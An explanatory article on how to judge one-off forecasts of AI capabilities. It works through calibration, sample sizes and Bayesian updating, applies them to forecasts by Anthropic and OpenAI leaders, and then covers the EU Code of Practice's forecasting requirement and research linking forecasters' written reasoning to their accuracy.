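# How to check a one-off forecast of AI capabilities

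## Why one outcome cannot verify a probability

A capability forecast is a statement about what AI systems will or will not be able to do by some date. AI companies make many of these forecasts. The best-known concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years. Other forecasts are narrower, such as that a model will pass a certain test by the end of next year, or that no model will manage some dangerous task before then.

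Many forecasts of AI capabilities are one-off forecasts, meaning predictions of a single event by someone with no scored record on comparable questions. They are hard to check because a forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance has already allowed a 20% chance that it won't happen. If it doesn't happen, 80% may still have been the right probability. If it does, forecasters who said 60% or 95% also thought it likely, so the outcome does little to show which forecast was best.

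### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasting researchers therefore judge probabilities across many forecasts. They take all the events to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance and calculate what share of them happened. The forecaster is well calibrated if that share is about 70% and the shares also match at other probabilities, such as 20%, 50% and 90%. Discrimination is a separate skill, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

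The usual example of a forecaster who can be checked is one who predicts rain, and *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) builds its theory around this example. Each day the forecaster states a probability of rain for the next day, so a year yields 365 pairs of forecast and outcome. If we plot the frequency of rain against the stated probability, a well-calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal, as experienced weather forecasters' points roughly do.

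A company that predicts one AI ability by one date supplies one forecast and one outcome. The observed frequency is then either 0% or 100%, so any forecast between those extremes misses the diagonal on a calibration plot, however good it was.

Unlike the weather forecaster, the company can also influence the outcome it predicts, because it is developing the technology. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up development. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to keep. So when a developer's forecast comes true, the reason may be foresight, or it may be that the developer put more people on the problem.

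### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose a forecaster says 80% every time, and a sceptic suspects that the events really happen 70% of the time. How many forecasts would settle it? The standard calculation needs two tolerances. Let the sceptic accept a 5% risk of condemning a forecaster who is in fact calibrated (a one-sided 5% test), and ask for an 80% chance of catching one who is not (80% power). Then the number of forecasts is

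$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} + 0.842\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.8 - 0.7}\right)^2 \approx 109$$

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In a run of 109, the calibrated forecaster expects about 87 hits and the overconfident one about 76, and the dividing line falls near 80. Finer suspicions cost more. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 420 forecasts, while telling 80% from a coin flip takes only about 13.

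One forecast is far too few to test calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, one in five doesn't happen, so a single miss is not enough to reject the forecast at the 5% level. The same is true when a developer says only "probably". A single miss justifies rejection at that level only if the stated probability was above 95%, and it strictly disproves a forecast only if the stated probability was 0% or 100%.

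The 109 forecasts also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in September 2024 who answers many questions about American politics and economics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a forecaster who just assumes one winner has a fair chance of doing well on all of those questions at once. Capability forecasts can be linked in the same way, since a dozen predictions about a dozen benchmarks may all depend on whether the next big training run works. If every pair of outcomes has a modest correlation of 0.2, then 109 forecasts estimate the hit rate about as precisely as five independent ones would, and adding more barely helps.

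Election forecasts are also hard to verify. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* that presidential elections are too rare for anyone to show much forecasting skill. A one-off AI forecast is even harder to check, because elections at least repeat the same kind of event every four years.

### What a single outcome can do

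None of this makes a single outcome worthless. It carries some information about the forecaster, and Bayes' rule gives the amount.

Take a reader who cannot tell whether a developer is informed or is guessing, and gives even odds. If the developer is informed, the reader thinks, the predicted event has a 90% chance of happening. If the developer is uninformed, it has a 50% chance. Now the event happens. The "informed and happened" branch had probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the "uninformed and happened" branch 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the chance that the developer is informed is now 0.45 / 0.70, or 64%. Had the event not happened, the branches would have been 0.05 and 0.25, and the chance would have dropped to 17%. Readers who start elsewhere end elsewhere:

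| Chance of "informed" beforehand | If the event happens | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 64% | 17% |
| 90% | 94% | 64% |

A miss is stronger evidence than a hit here, because the event had at least an even chance under both hypotheses. A reader who starts from even odds would need about five such hits in a row, on independent events, to become 95% sure that the developer is informed.

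How much one hit should raise a reader's confidence that the developer is informed depends almost entirely on how likely an uninformed developer's prediction was to come true. If that chance was 85%, perhaps because the target was a benchmark that was about to be beaten, a hit raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 51%. If it was only 10%, the same hit raises it to 90%. A forecast that comes true when most people expected it to fail is therefore good evidence that its author was informed. It still does not verify the stated probability, because a hit is only 1.125 times as likely if the true chance was 90% as if it was 80%, which is too small a difference to change a reader's mind.

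### Whether a single event has a probability at all

The arithmetic so far assumes that "the chance of this event" means something. People have long disputed this, and the two main camps would check a developer's 80% forecast in different ways.

For frequentists, the probability of an attribute within a group of cases (the reference class) is the proportion of cases that have it, or would have it if the series went on forever. Richard von Mises held the strict form of this view and concluded that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*). A developer's 80% forecast for one event would be meaningless for the same reason. The encyclopedia objects that von Mises defines probability only for infinite sequences, so by his own standard a million deaths have no probability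 either.

A less strict frequentist can put the single event into a class and use the frequency in that class, but every event belongs to many classes. A company's prediction that a model will do a month of software work unaided by 2028 could be grouped with that company's past deadlines, with all AI companies' claims about benchmarks, or with product announcements in every industry, and we have no reason to expect the same success rate in all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

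*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) concedes that nobody can measure an individual probability, but observes that a model which issues many of them also implies averages over large groups, and that data can prove those averages wrong. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a problem, because different prediction methods may be calibrated on different sets of cases, and one can pick a method that promises calibration on the cases one cares about. Both arguments seem right for a method that produces many forecasts, but they offer little help with an executive's judgement in an interview, which may not come from a method that anybody else could repeat.

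Bruno de Finetti treated a probability as a price, which can apply to a single event. Saying 80% means regarding 80 cents as the fair price, for buying or selling, of a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. This view also allows a limited test of a forecast. If a developer puts 70% on a model passing an exam and 50% on its failing, the developer should be willing to buy both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay a dollar, so the developer is certain to lose 20 cents. Probabilities that guarantee a loss are called incoherent, and a reader can detect them without waiting for the outcome.

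Coherence is a weak requirement, though. In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane gives the example of someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day, and who is still coherent. De Finetti's view therefore gives a developer's sincere 80% a clear meaning, as a report of what the developer believes, but doesn't settle whether anyone else should believe it.

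Some philosophers offer a third reading of probability, as the strength of a physical situation's tendency to produce an event. Donald Gillies objects that nobody can test such a claim about a single case, which is the same problem as checking a one-off forecast.

Calibration looks like a bridge between beliefs and frequencies, and van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration*, proposed it as exactly that: a justification for personal probabilities in terms of frequencies. Dawid had by then shown that the bridge has something odd about it. His forecaster works in sequence, learning each outcome before making the next forecast. Choose any set of days to test him on, by any rule, so long as the decision to include a day uses only what he knew before that day's outcome. After $k$ days, let $p_k$ be the proportion of the test days on which it rained and $\pi_k$ his average forecast for them. Dawid proved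 that if the forecaster is coherent and the test set keeps growing, he must assign probability one to

$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0.$$

In the proof, each error (outcome minus forecast) averages zero by the forecaster's own probabilities, given everything he knew beforehand. He therefore cannot expect to err consistently in one direction, and his average error approaches zero as the number of days grows.

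In other words, a coherent forecaster must be certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run, whatever his record so far. Dawid found this hard to accept, since real forecasters are often badly calibrated and sensible ones know it. He concluded that people should treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical system, using them while they work and correcting them when they don't match the record, even though correcting them breaks the rules of coherence. Kadane accepted the theorem but didn't find it alarming. He argued that nobody could write down in advance how they would respond to every future discovery, and that no finite run of outcomes contradicts a claim about an infinite one. Oakes (1985) added that for any forecasting system, one can construct a sequence of weather in which the long-run frequency of rain on days with a given forecast differs from that forecast.

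The theorem implies that forecasters who are coherent and learn as they go expect to be calibrated, whether they are good or bad at forecasting. A reader with only one forecast therefore can't treat a developer's confidence in its own judgement as evidence that the judgement is good.

Developers often lack the feedback as well. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that forecasters who do not learn outcomes along the way should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. A company that publishes five predictions for 2028 on the same day, all based on the same trend, gets no feedback between predictions and has no grounds to treat them as independent. It should itself expect to be right or wrong about them more or less together.

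*On Individual Risk* (2014) gives a practical reason to care about Dawid's personal probability for a single case. Others can compare his many forecasts with what happened, and discount this one if those turn out badly. He adds that a valid forecast depends on the information behind it. A company that has seen its own unreleased results might say 90% where an outsider says 40%, and both could be well calibrated over many forecasts. But a one-off forecaster has no such record to check.

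### Calibration is not skill

Even a forecaster with a long record of good calibration can be of little use. Dawid notes that someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as their forecast every day will be calibrated, but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which the better forecaster has worse measured calibration. A conclave of 100 cardinals elects one of them pope. A lazy forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five front-runners, or 20%, is elected, and none of the other 95 are, so this forecaster's measured calibration is much worse. But the informed forecaster gave the eventual pope ten times the probability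 that the lazy one did, and has a better Brier score, a standard measure of error that rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

The example also illustrates the sample-size problem, because all hundred questions were about one conclave. The informed forecaster had put the chance that one of the five would win at 50%, and one of them did. A single election can't show that this forecast was miscalibrated. It appears so only when the conclave is counted as a hundred separate events.

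A forecaster who always predicts no change in AI capabilities may do well until a change occurs, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere notes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening in any year, it will take fifty years on average to happen, and until then someone who forecasts 0% will have a slightly better record than someone who correctly forecasts 2%. A developer that has correctly said "not yet" about a dangerous ability for several years may be in the same position as the person who forecasts 0%.

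### No resolved cases for general AI

The bulk method does not work for AGI. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, describe AGI as a one-time event that had not occurred, so there are no resolved forecasts to judge forecasters by. Most older predictions were also informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking. The RAND team therefore rates predictions of a specific arrival date as a signal of low robustness.

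Sarma and colleagues warn against relying instead on a forecaster's record on shorter-term questions, because someone may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90% on a named exam by next year and poorly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence in general. Sempere suggests this could happen because "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for questions that resolve in months but may be a bad one for questions that resolve in decades. The RAND team also finds no empirical basis for choosing whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the subject, or to superforecasters, who were selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

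This argument is weaker against narrower claims. A prediction about a named test can be checked in a year or two, and a developer that published enough such predictions, about sufficiently different abilities, would build a record that outsiders could score.

Since the RAND review came out, some people have announced that AGI has arrived. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, did so in September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists. The forecasting platform Metaculus has two questions on when general AI will arrive, one of them for a weaker version,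 and its forecasters' median dates in 2026 were September 2027 and November 2030. If Huang and Brockman are right, AGI forecasters now have one resolved case, but no agreed rule for deciding which of them were right.

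## Turning a developer's statement into a claim that can be checked

Huang and Brockman announced that AGI had arrived without a definition agreed beforehand, so each reader can judge their claims by a different standard. Readers of a developer's forecast can avoid this problem by writing down what would count as the forecast coming true before they know the outcome. They first find the developer's exact words and decide whether those words are a forecast at all. Then they specify the event, the date, the probability, the conditions under which the forecast applies, and the resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding whether the event happened.

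Few statements settle all of these. If the wording allows two readings, it is better to record both than to choose one, because people who choose after the outcome is known tend to pick the reading that gives the verdict they already wanted.

### Find the original wording

In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027. This is its term for systems that match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. The forecast went to the White House as part of the company's recommendations on AI policy. An analysis from autumn 2025 by an AI safety research organisation, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, points out that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worded the forecast in at least three ways:

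| Where it appeared | Wording | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* | it "could come as early as 2026", but might "take much longer" | a possibility |
| Anthropic's submission to the White House | it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | a possibility, with a later end date |
| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | more likely than not |

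Anthropic's blog post attributed the sentence to Amodei's essay, but he was much less sure in the essay. Someone who read only the blog post would hold him to a confidence he hadn't expressed in the essay. The end date also differs, since "2027" allows many more months than "early 2027".

Redwood Research treats this forecast as Anthropic's official view, because Amodei made it and co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that something like it still stood. But Redwood knew of nobody else at the company who expected powerful AI so soon. A miss would therefore be much stronger evidence about the judgement of Anthropic's leaders than about that of its researchers.

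### Separate forecasts from goals and sales claims

OpenAI set targets of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and automating AI research by March 2028. A company can sensibly set a target that it thinks it has only a 30% chance of meeting, perhaps because an ambitious date makes people work faster. So although each of these targets has an event and a date, as a forecast does, missing one wouldn't necessarily be a forecasting error.

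Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the dates as "our internal goals and goal timelines". He also said "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them", although "wrong" usually describes a prediction rather than a missed goal. Redwood Research concluded that OpenAI had left unclear how confident it was and how far the March 2028 date was a prediction. The fairest way to record the intern target is as a goal with no stated probability. It implies little more than that OpenAI thought success plausible enough to plan around.

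September 2026 has now passed, and the word "intern" gives an outsider little to judge by. An intern might be a system that runs experiments a researcher has designed, or one that takes a vague question and returns a result weeks later. Redwood's description of an AI that could do most of a junior research engineer's job is much more precise. The AI would complete 90% of the engineering tasks that take a decent human engineer a few weeks, and more than half of those that take many months. Redwood also specified that the tasks should be chosen at random from the company's real work, and that the human engineer should have the right skills but no special knowledge of the task. If OpenAI had published a similar criterion with its target, its own staff could have counted the successes.

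Sales claims are harder to spot, because nobody labels them. One test is to ask the speaker which outcome would show they were wrong. A sentence such as "our models will transform science in the coming years" fails this test, because almost any future would fit it. A chief executive who is raising money can still make a precise forecast that readers can check, so a commercial motive alone doesn't make a statement a sales claim.

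### Put numbers on the words

Developers seldom state a probability. They say that something is likely, or that they expect it, and readers then supply very different numbers.

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled that he and his colleagues had warned in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. So even people who agree on a forecast's wording may disagree about the probability it expresses.

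Publishing a scale that defines probability words does not ensure that readers understand them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that people tended to assign less extreme numbers to the panel's words than it intended, and that they differed a good deal from one another. Their answers were closer to the panel's meaning when the sentence included the numerical range beside the word.

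Redwood Research read "we expect" in Anthropic's forecast as a probability above 50%, and words such as "could" as perhaps 25% or more. It used about 50% as a working assumption for Anthropic's probability. Redwood's own estimate, made in autumn 2025, was about 6%.

The choice of number affects how strongly the outcome would favour one forecaster over the other. We measure this by dividing the probability one forecaster gave to what happened by the probability the other gave it. If powerful AI arrives on time, for instance, and Anthropic meant 50%, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.06, or about 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

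| What Anthropic meant | If powerful AI arrives on time | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 4.2 to 1 for Anthropic | 1.3 to 1 for Redwood |
| 50% | 8.3 to 1 for Anthropic | 1.9 to 1 for Redwood |
| 75% | 12.5 to 1 for Anthropic | 3.8 to 1 for Redwood |

If the predicted capability arrives on time, that would clearly favour Anthropic on any of these readings. A miss would be almost no evidence against the company if it meant 25%, but fairly serious evidence if it meant 75%. Vague wording therefore protects a forecaster mainly when the event doesn't happen. So it seems better to record a range, perhaps 25% to 75% here, and check whether the conclusion holds at both ends.

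Other statements by the same speaker can narrow the range. Anthropic's submission also asserted that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means before late January 2029. Redwood took this to imply a probability of maybe 80%. Anything built by mid-2027 will also have been built by 2029, so a coherent forecast for mid-2027 can be no higher than about 80%. The sentence gives no useful lower limit, and Redwood thought it could fit with a probability of only 25% by early 2027.

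### Fix the event, the date and the conditions

Amodei's essay describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. Such an AI can use any tool that a remote worker can. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

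This is vivid, but two people could look at the same system and disagree about whether it qualifies. Redwood Research tried to make it checkable by asking what work such a system could take over, and inferred three abilities:

- It could do all or nearly all of AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as people would move the field forward.
- In most relevant scientific fields, it could do nearly all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory, once it had enough background.
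- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough computing power to do them all at once.

Redwood would call the forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously had none of these abilities. This rule is generous, because Amodei's description seems to require all three. If AI systems can run AI research by themselves by then but still can't do most office jobs, the forecast would be neither clearly false by Redwood's rule nor clearly true by Amodei's description. Resolution criteria should cover such partial outcomes. One simple way is to name a single deciding ability, and Redwood suggests automated AI research as the minimum. It expects this to be fairly easy to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

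Redwood was also generous in setting the July date, since it would itself read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, not the first six. The wording that Anthropic sent to the White House gives the company until the end of December 2027. A system that arrived in May 2027 would be late on the four-month reading and on time on the other two. As of December 2026, the forecast is unresolved on all three.

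Anthropic forecast that powerful AI would emerge, which could happen without the public seeing it if a company kept its best model to itself. Redwood accepted that a secret system would count, but expected strong public evidence to follow soon, either because the company would release a system close to that level or because information would come out in other ways.

A forecast's conditions are easy to overlook. Anthropic's submission begins its forecast with "Based on current research trajectories". If a war cut off the supply of chips, or governments paused the training of new models, Anthropic could fairly say that its forecast no longer applied. But a forecaster could also abuse such a clause by claiming, after a miss, that the trajectory had changed. The remedy is to list beforehand the events that would void the forecast, and to treat any other surprise as part of the uncertainty the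 forecaster accepted. Redwood's forecast of three abilities is also conditional. It concerns what AI systems could do if companies used them for those purposes and regulators allowed it, so slow adoption by employers would not make the forecast false.

### Decide whose code counts

In March 2025 Amodei made a forecast with a much nearer date. He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months we "may be" in a world where AI writes practically all of it.

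The forecast gives a percentage and a deadline that fell between June and September 2025, but he didn't specify whose code he meant. "We" could refer to Anthropic, AI companies or everyone. The phrase "a world where" in his next sentence favours the broadest reading.

Redwood Research concluded in autumn 2025 that the forecast hadn't come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. It estimated that AI was then probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed to the company's codebase, and a larger share of code such as single-use scripts. Anthropic has since reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* (2026).

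| Code that counts | Evidence | Verdict for September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All code written anywhere | AI had probably not reached 90% even at Anthropic, which makes one of the main coding tools | almost certainly false |
| Code merged at Anthropic | probably a majority in autumn 2025, more than 80% in May 2026 | very probably false, though AI came fairly close within a year |
| All code written at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | a larger share than of committed code, with no published count | open |

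So Amodei was probably wrong about the date under the two readings that have evidence. He was right about the direction of the change and, at his own company, not far off about its size. People who expected AI to go on writing a few percent of Anthropic's code were much further off. A verdict of "false" leaves this out, which is a reason to record how far off a forecast was in both size and time.

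The second half of his statement can't be wrong as it stands, because he gave no probability. He said we "may be" in such a world by March 2026, which is true even if the chance was only 5%. A reader can only note the most natural reading, perhaps a chance between 20% and 60%, and accept that the outcome will be weak evidence either way.

Another weakness of the percentage is that it doesn't measure what most people want to know. Redwood pointed out that Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40% from Claude in 2025, when it was already writing much of their code. By Anthropic's 2026 figures, a typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If Claude writes 80% of that, people write the other 20%, which is 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge in total. The AI's share can therefore become very large while people write as much code as before,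 because the AI adds code that nobody would otherwise have written. Even if Amodei's forecast had come true on time, it would not have shown how much AI had affected engineers' work.

### The duty to forecast in the EU Code of Practice

Executives choose when to make forecasts like these and how to word them, but the EU now asks developers for forecasts in a set form. Its AI Act places special obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. Companies can meet those obligations by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory writes a framework that explains how it will manage four main kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model.

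For each kind of risk, the company defines tiers, which are levels of model capability that call for stronger safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that none of the company's models has reached. Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The company must make its best efforts to gather relevant information from the use of its models after release, and it reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

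In principle, this supplies most of what the executives' statements lack. The tier specifies the event, the stated assumptions serve as conditions, and the annual review could turn a one-off forecast into a series. The people who led the drafting assumed that the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies. With four risks each, that would produce 20 to 60 forecasts per round, although many would not be independent because they would depend on the same advances in AI.

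The main thing missing is a probability. A company that writes "between 2027 and 2029" has given a range of dates, as the Code allows, but a reader can't tell whether it means a 50% chance or a 95% chance. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, offers a better form in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that companies may copy. It has blanks for the probability of passing the current tier within a given number of months, and for the dates by which the company sees a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. Suppose a company filled in 6, 15 and 36 months. If its model passed the tier after four months, a reader would know that the company had given this at most a 10% chance of happening so soon.

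How easily a claim can be checked also depends on how precisely the company defines its tiers. METR's sample tier for cyberattacks is a model that solves, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework for the EU, the top cyber tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, which leaves unclear how many systems count as "many". OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and has treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. OpenAI could therefore forecast either that a model will have the ability or that OpenAI will decide to act as if it does. The decision may come first, and is much easier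 for outsiders to check.

Vague thresholds are common in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best 34%. They found that companies often defined thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but no measurable conditions, which made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A forecast of when a model will pass such a threshold would be just as hard to check.

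In March 2026 a taskforce of the companies that have signed the Code discussed pooling their forecasts anonymously. The Code allows a company's estimate to draw on forecasts produced with other providers. Pooling might make companies more candid, because no rival or journalist could hold any one of them to a date, but the anonymity would also prevent readers from learning which companies forecast well. The companies would also have to agree on a common event, as each now forecasts its own next tier. The taskforce's next meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered monitoring models after release, what companies may do when a competitor releases an unsafe system, and copyright. CADE's account of the meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), does not mention pooled forecasts.

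Neither OpenAI nor xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has included the estimates in its public framework. OpenAI describes its tiers for three of the four risks but gives no dates for reaching them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) mentions risk tiers but doesn't describe them, and it lists forecasting general trends as one of the company's methods but gives no forecast. In December 2025, Anthropic said its compliance framework covers capability tiers, safeguards, security and incident response, and did not mention timelines.

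The companies may still have made the estimates. They need to publish only summaries of their frameworks, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains, but the EU's AI Office receives the full text within five business days of its confirmation. The AI Office can therefore see forecasts that the public can't. It gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent companies its first formal requests on 24 August. It is less certain that the AI Office has the staff to check the forecasts. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI, and they urged it to set up a unit for this.

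## Judging whether the published reasoning supports the forecast

In its Code of Practice, the EU asks companies to justify their estimates, but a justification only helps readers who can judge whether it is sound. That ability matters most for one-off forecasts, where the published reasons may be all a reader has.

### What transparent reasoning contains

In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a guide to "reasoning transparency". This means writing so that a reader can see what supports each claim, how confident the author is, and what would change the conclusion. He wanted readers to be able to answer "How should I update my view in response to this?"

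His main advice is to open with a summary that links each conclusion to the argument for it, and to point out which considerations matter most. He criticises one of his own reports, on carbohydrates and obesity, for not making clear that randomised trials had influenced him more than any other evidence. Authors should also say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. This might be a careful reading of studies they are qualified to assess, a quick skim of studies they are not qualified to assess, an expert's opinion, or a general intuition about how the world works.

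Muehlhauser accepts phrases such as "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which few scientific papers would print. Such a phrase shows readers which claim to check first. He also thinks most authors shouldn't go as far as the charity evaluator GiveWell, which supports its review of one malaria charity with 125 endnotes.

To see how this works for a capability forecast, suppose that an invented company, Larkfield, publishes this paragraph in December 2026:

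> Our AI agents will soon handle whole software projects. Progress this year has been extraordinary, our internal results are very strong, and leading experts agree that only engineering problems remain. We expect to reach this milestone by the end of 2027.

It could have written this instead:

> We see a 55% chance that by 31 December 2027 one of our models will complete at least half of the 40 software projects in our published test set. Each project took one of our engineers about 20 working days. Our main reason is that the length of project our best model completes half the time has doubled every four months since mid-2025, and is now three working days (data attached). We are less sure that the trend will hold when instructions are vague. That worry comes from talking to six of our engineers, and we haven't tested it. We have set nine similar targets before and met five on time. If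 the doubling time rises to six months, we will lower our forecast to about 20%.

Muehlhauser's advice suggests some questions to ask of both versions:

| Question | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the conclusion, and how likely does the author think it is? | "whole software projects", "we expect" | half of 40 published projects, 55% |
| Which evidence matters most? | unclear | one trend |
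| What kind of support does each claim have? | unnamed experts and unpublished results | data for the trend, an untested impression for the main doubt |
| How often have similar forecasts come true? | no answer | five times out of nine |
| What would change the author's mind? | no answer | a doubling time of six months |

Readers of the second version can also redo the calculation. Going from three working days to 20 takes about 2.7 doublings, or 11 months at four months each. The trend therefore reaches the target in November 2027, with a month to spare, which fits a forecast of 55% much better than one of 90%. With a doubling time of six months, the trend would not reach the target until about April 2028.

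Larkfield could still be wrong. Someone who thinks vague instructions are a serious obstacle might reasonably say 30%, but they would know exactly where they disagree with the company, whereas readers of the first version can only decide whether to trust the company.

### Whether better reasons come with better forecasts

Muehlhauser's advice is based on experience and is about helping readers, not making forecasts accurate. Other researchers have tested whether people who give better reasons also forecast better, using tournaments in which thousands of people answer the same questions and many explain their answers.

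*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these studies. It used geopolitical tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran between 2010 and 2020. One question was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another used a comparison class, also called a reference class, by noting that the last known launch of this kind had been in 2017.

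The team took each forecaster's first explanation on each question and kept only people who had written explanations of at least ten words for at least ten questions. They trained a program to detect comparison classes using 200 explanations, two from each of 100 questions, one with a comparison class and one without. Another program scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for dialectical complexity, which means weighing conflicting views (more "howevers"), and separately for piling up reasons on one side (more "moreovers"). The team then averaged each person's scores and compared them with that person's accuracy, adjusted for question difficulty.

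The best forecasters used more comparison classes, wrote more about the past and weighed opposing views more. The organisers assigned training and teamwork at random. Both improve accuracy, and both also made people's explanations more like those of the best forecasters. This doesn't prove that the style of reasoning caused the accuracy, since training could have improved each separately.

An earlier study, *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong et al., 2020), found similar patterns on a public forecasting site. It showed that a program could pick out skilled forecasters and accurate predictions from the text alone. Better forecasters used more tentative words, such as "maybe" and "seems", and quoted more from outside sources. They also referred more to the past than to the present or future.

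In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested whether rewarding people for good reasoning, which goes with accuracy, also makes them more accurate. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to different kinds of accountability. Some expected to be graded on their accuracy, and others on how well their explanations followed guidelines for good reasoning. The people accountable for accuracy forecast better, and their lead grew over time. But the people accountable for reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which made others who read their explanations more accurate. This suggests that asking a developer for good reasons may help its readers more than it helps the developer.

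All this evidence is weaker when a reader has only one forecast. Karvetski's team averaged over at least ten explanations per person, and in one of their tournaments only 15 of 399 questions were about technology. Tournament forecasters also work fast. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* points out that nearly all tournaments have 30 or more questions, which makes it hard to spend ten hours on each. The results may not carry over to a report that took months to write.

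A single explanation may be only weak evidence that a forecaster is good. Suppose that 60% of good forecasters and 40% of poor ones cite a comparison class on a given question (these numbers are invented). A reader who starts with even odds that a forecaster is good should then move to 60% after seeing one cited. One correct forecast provides about as much evidence, and the explanation would provide less if companies learned which phrases impress readers.

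### The AI 2027 timelines model

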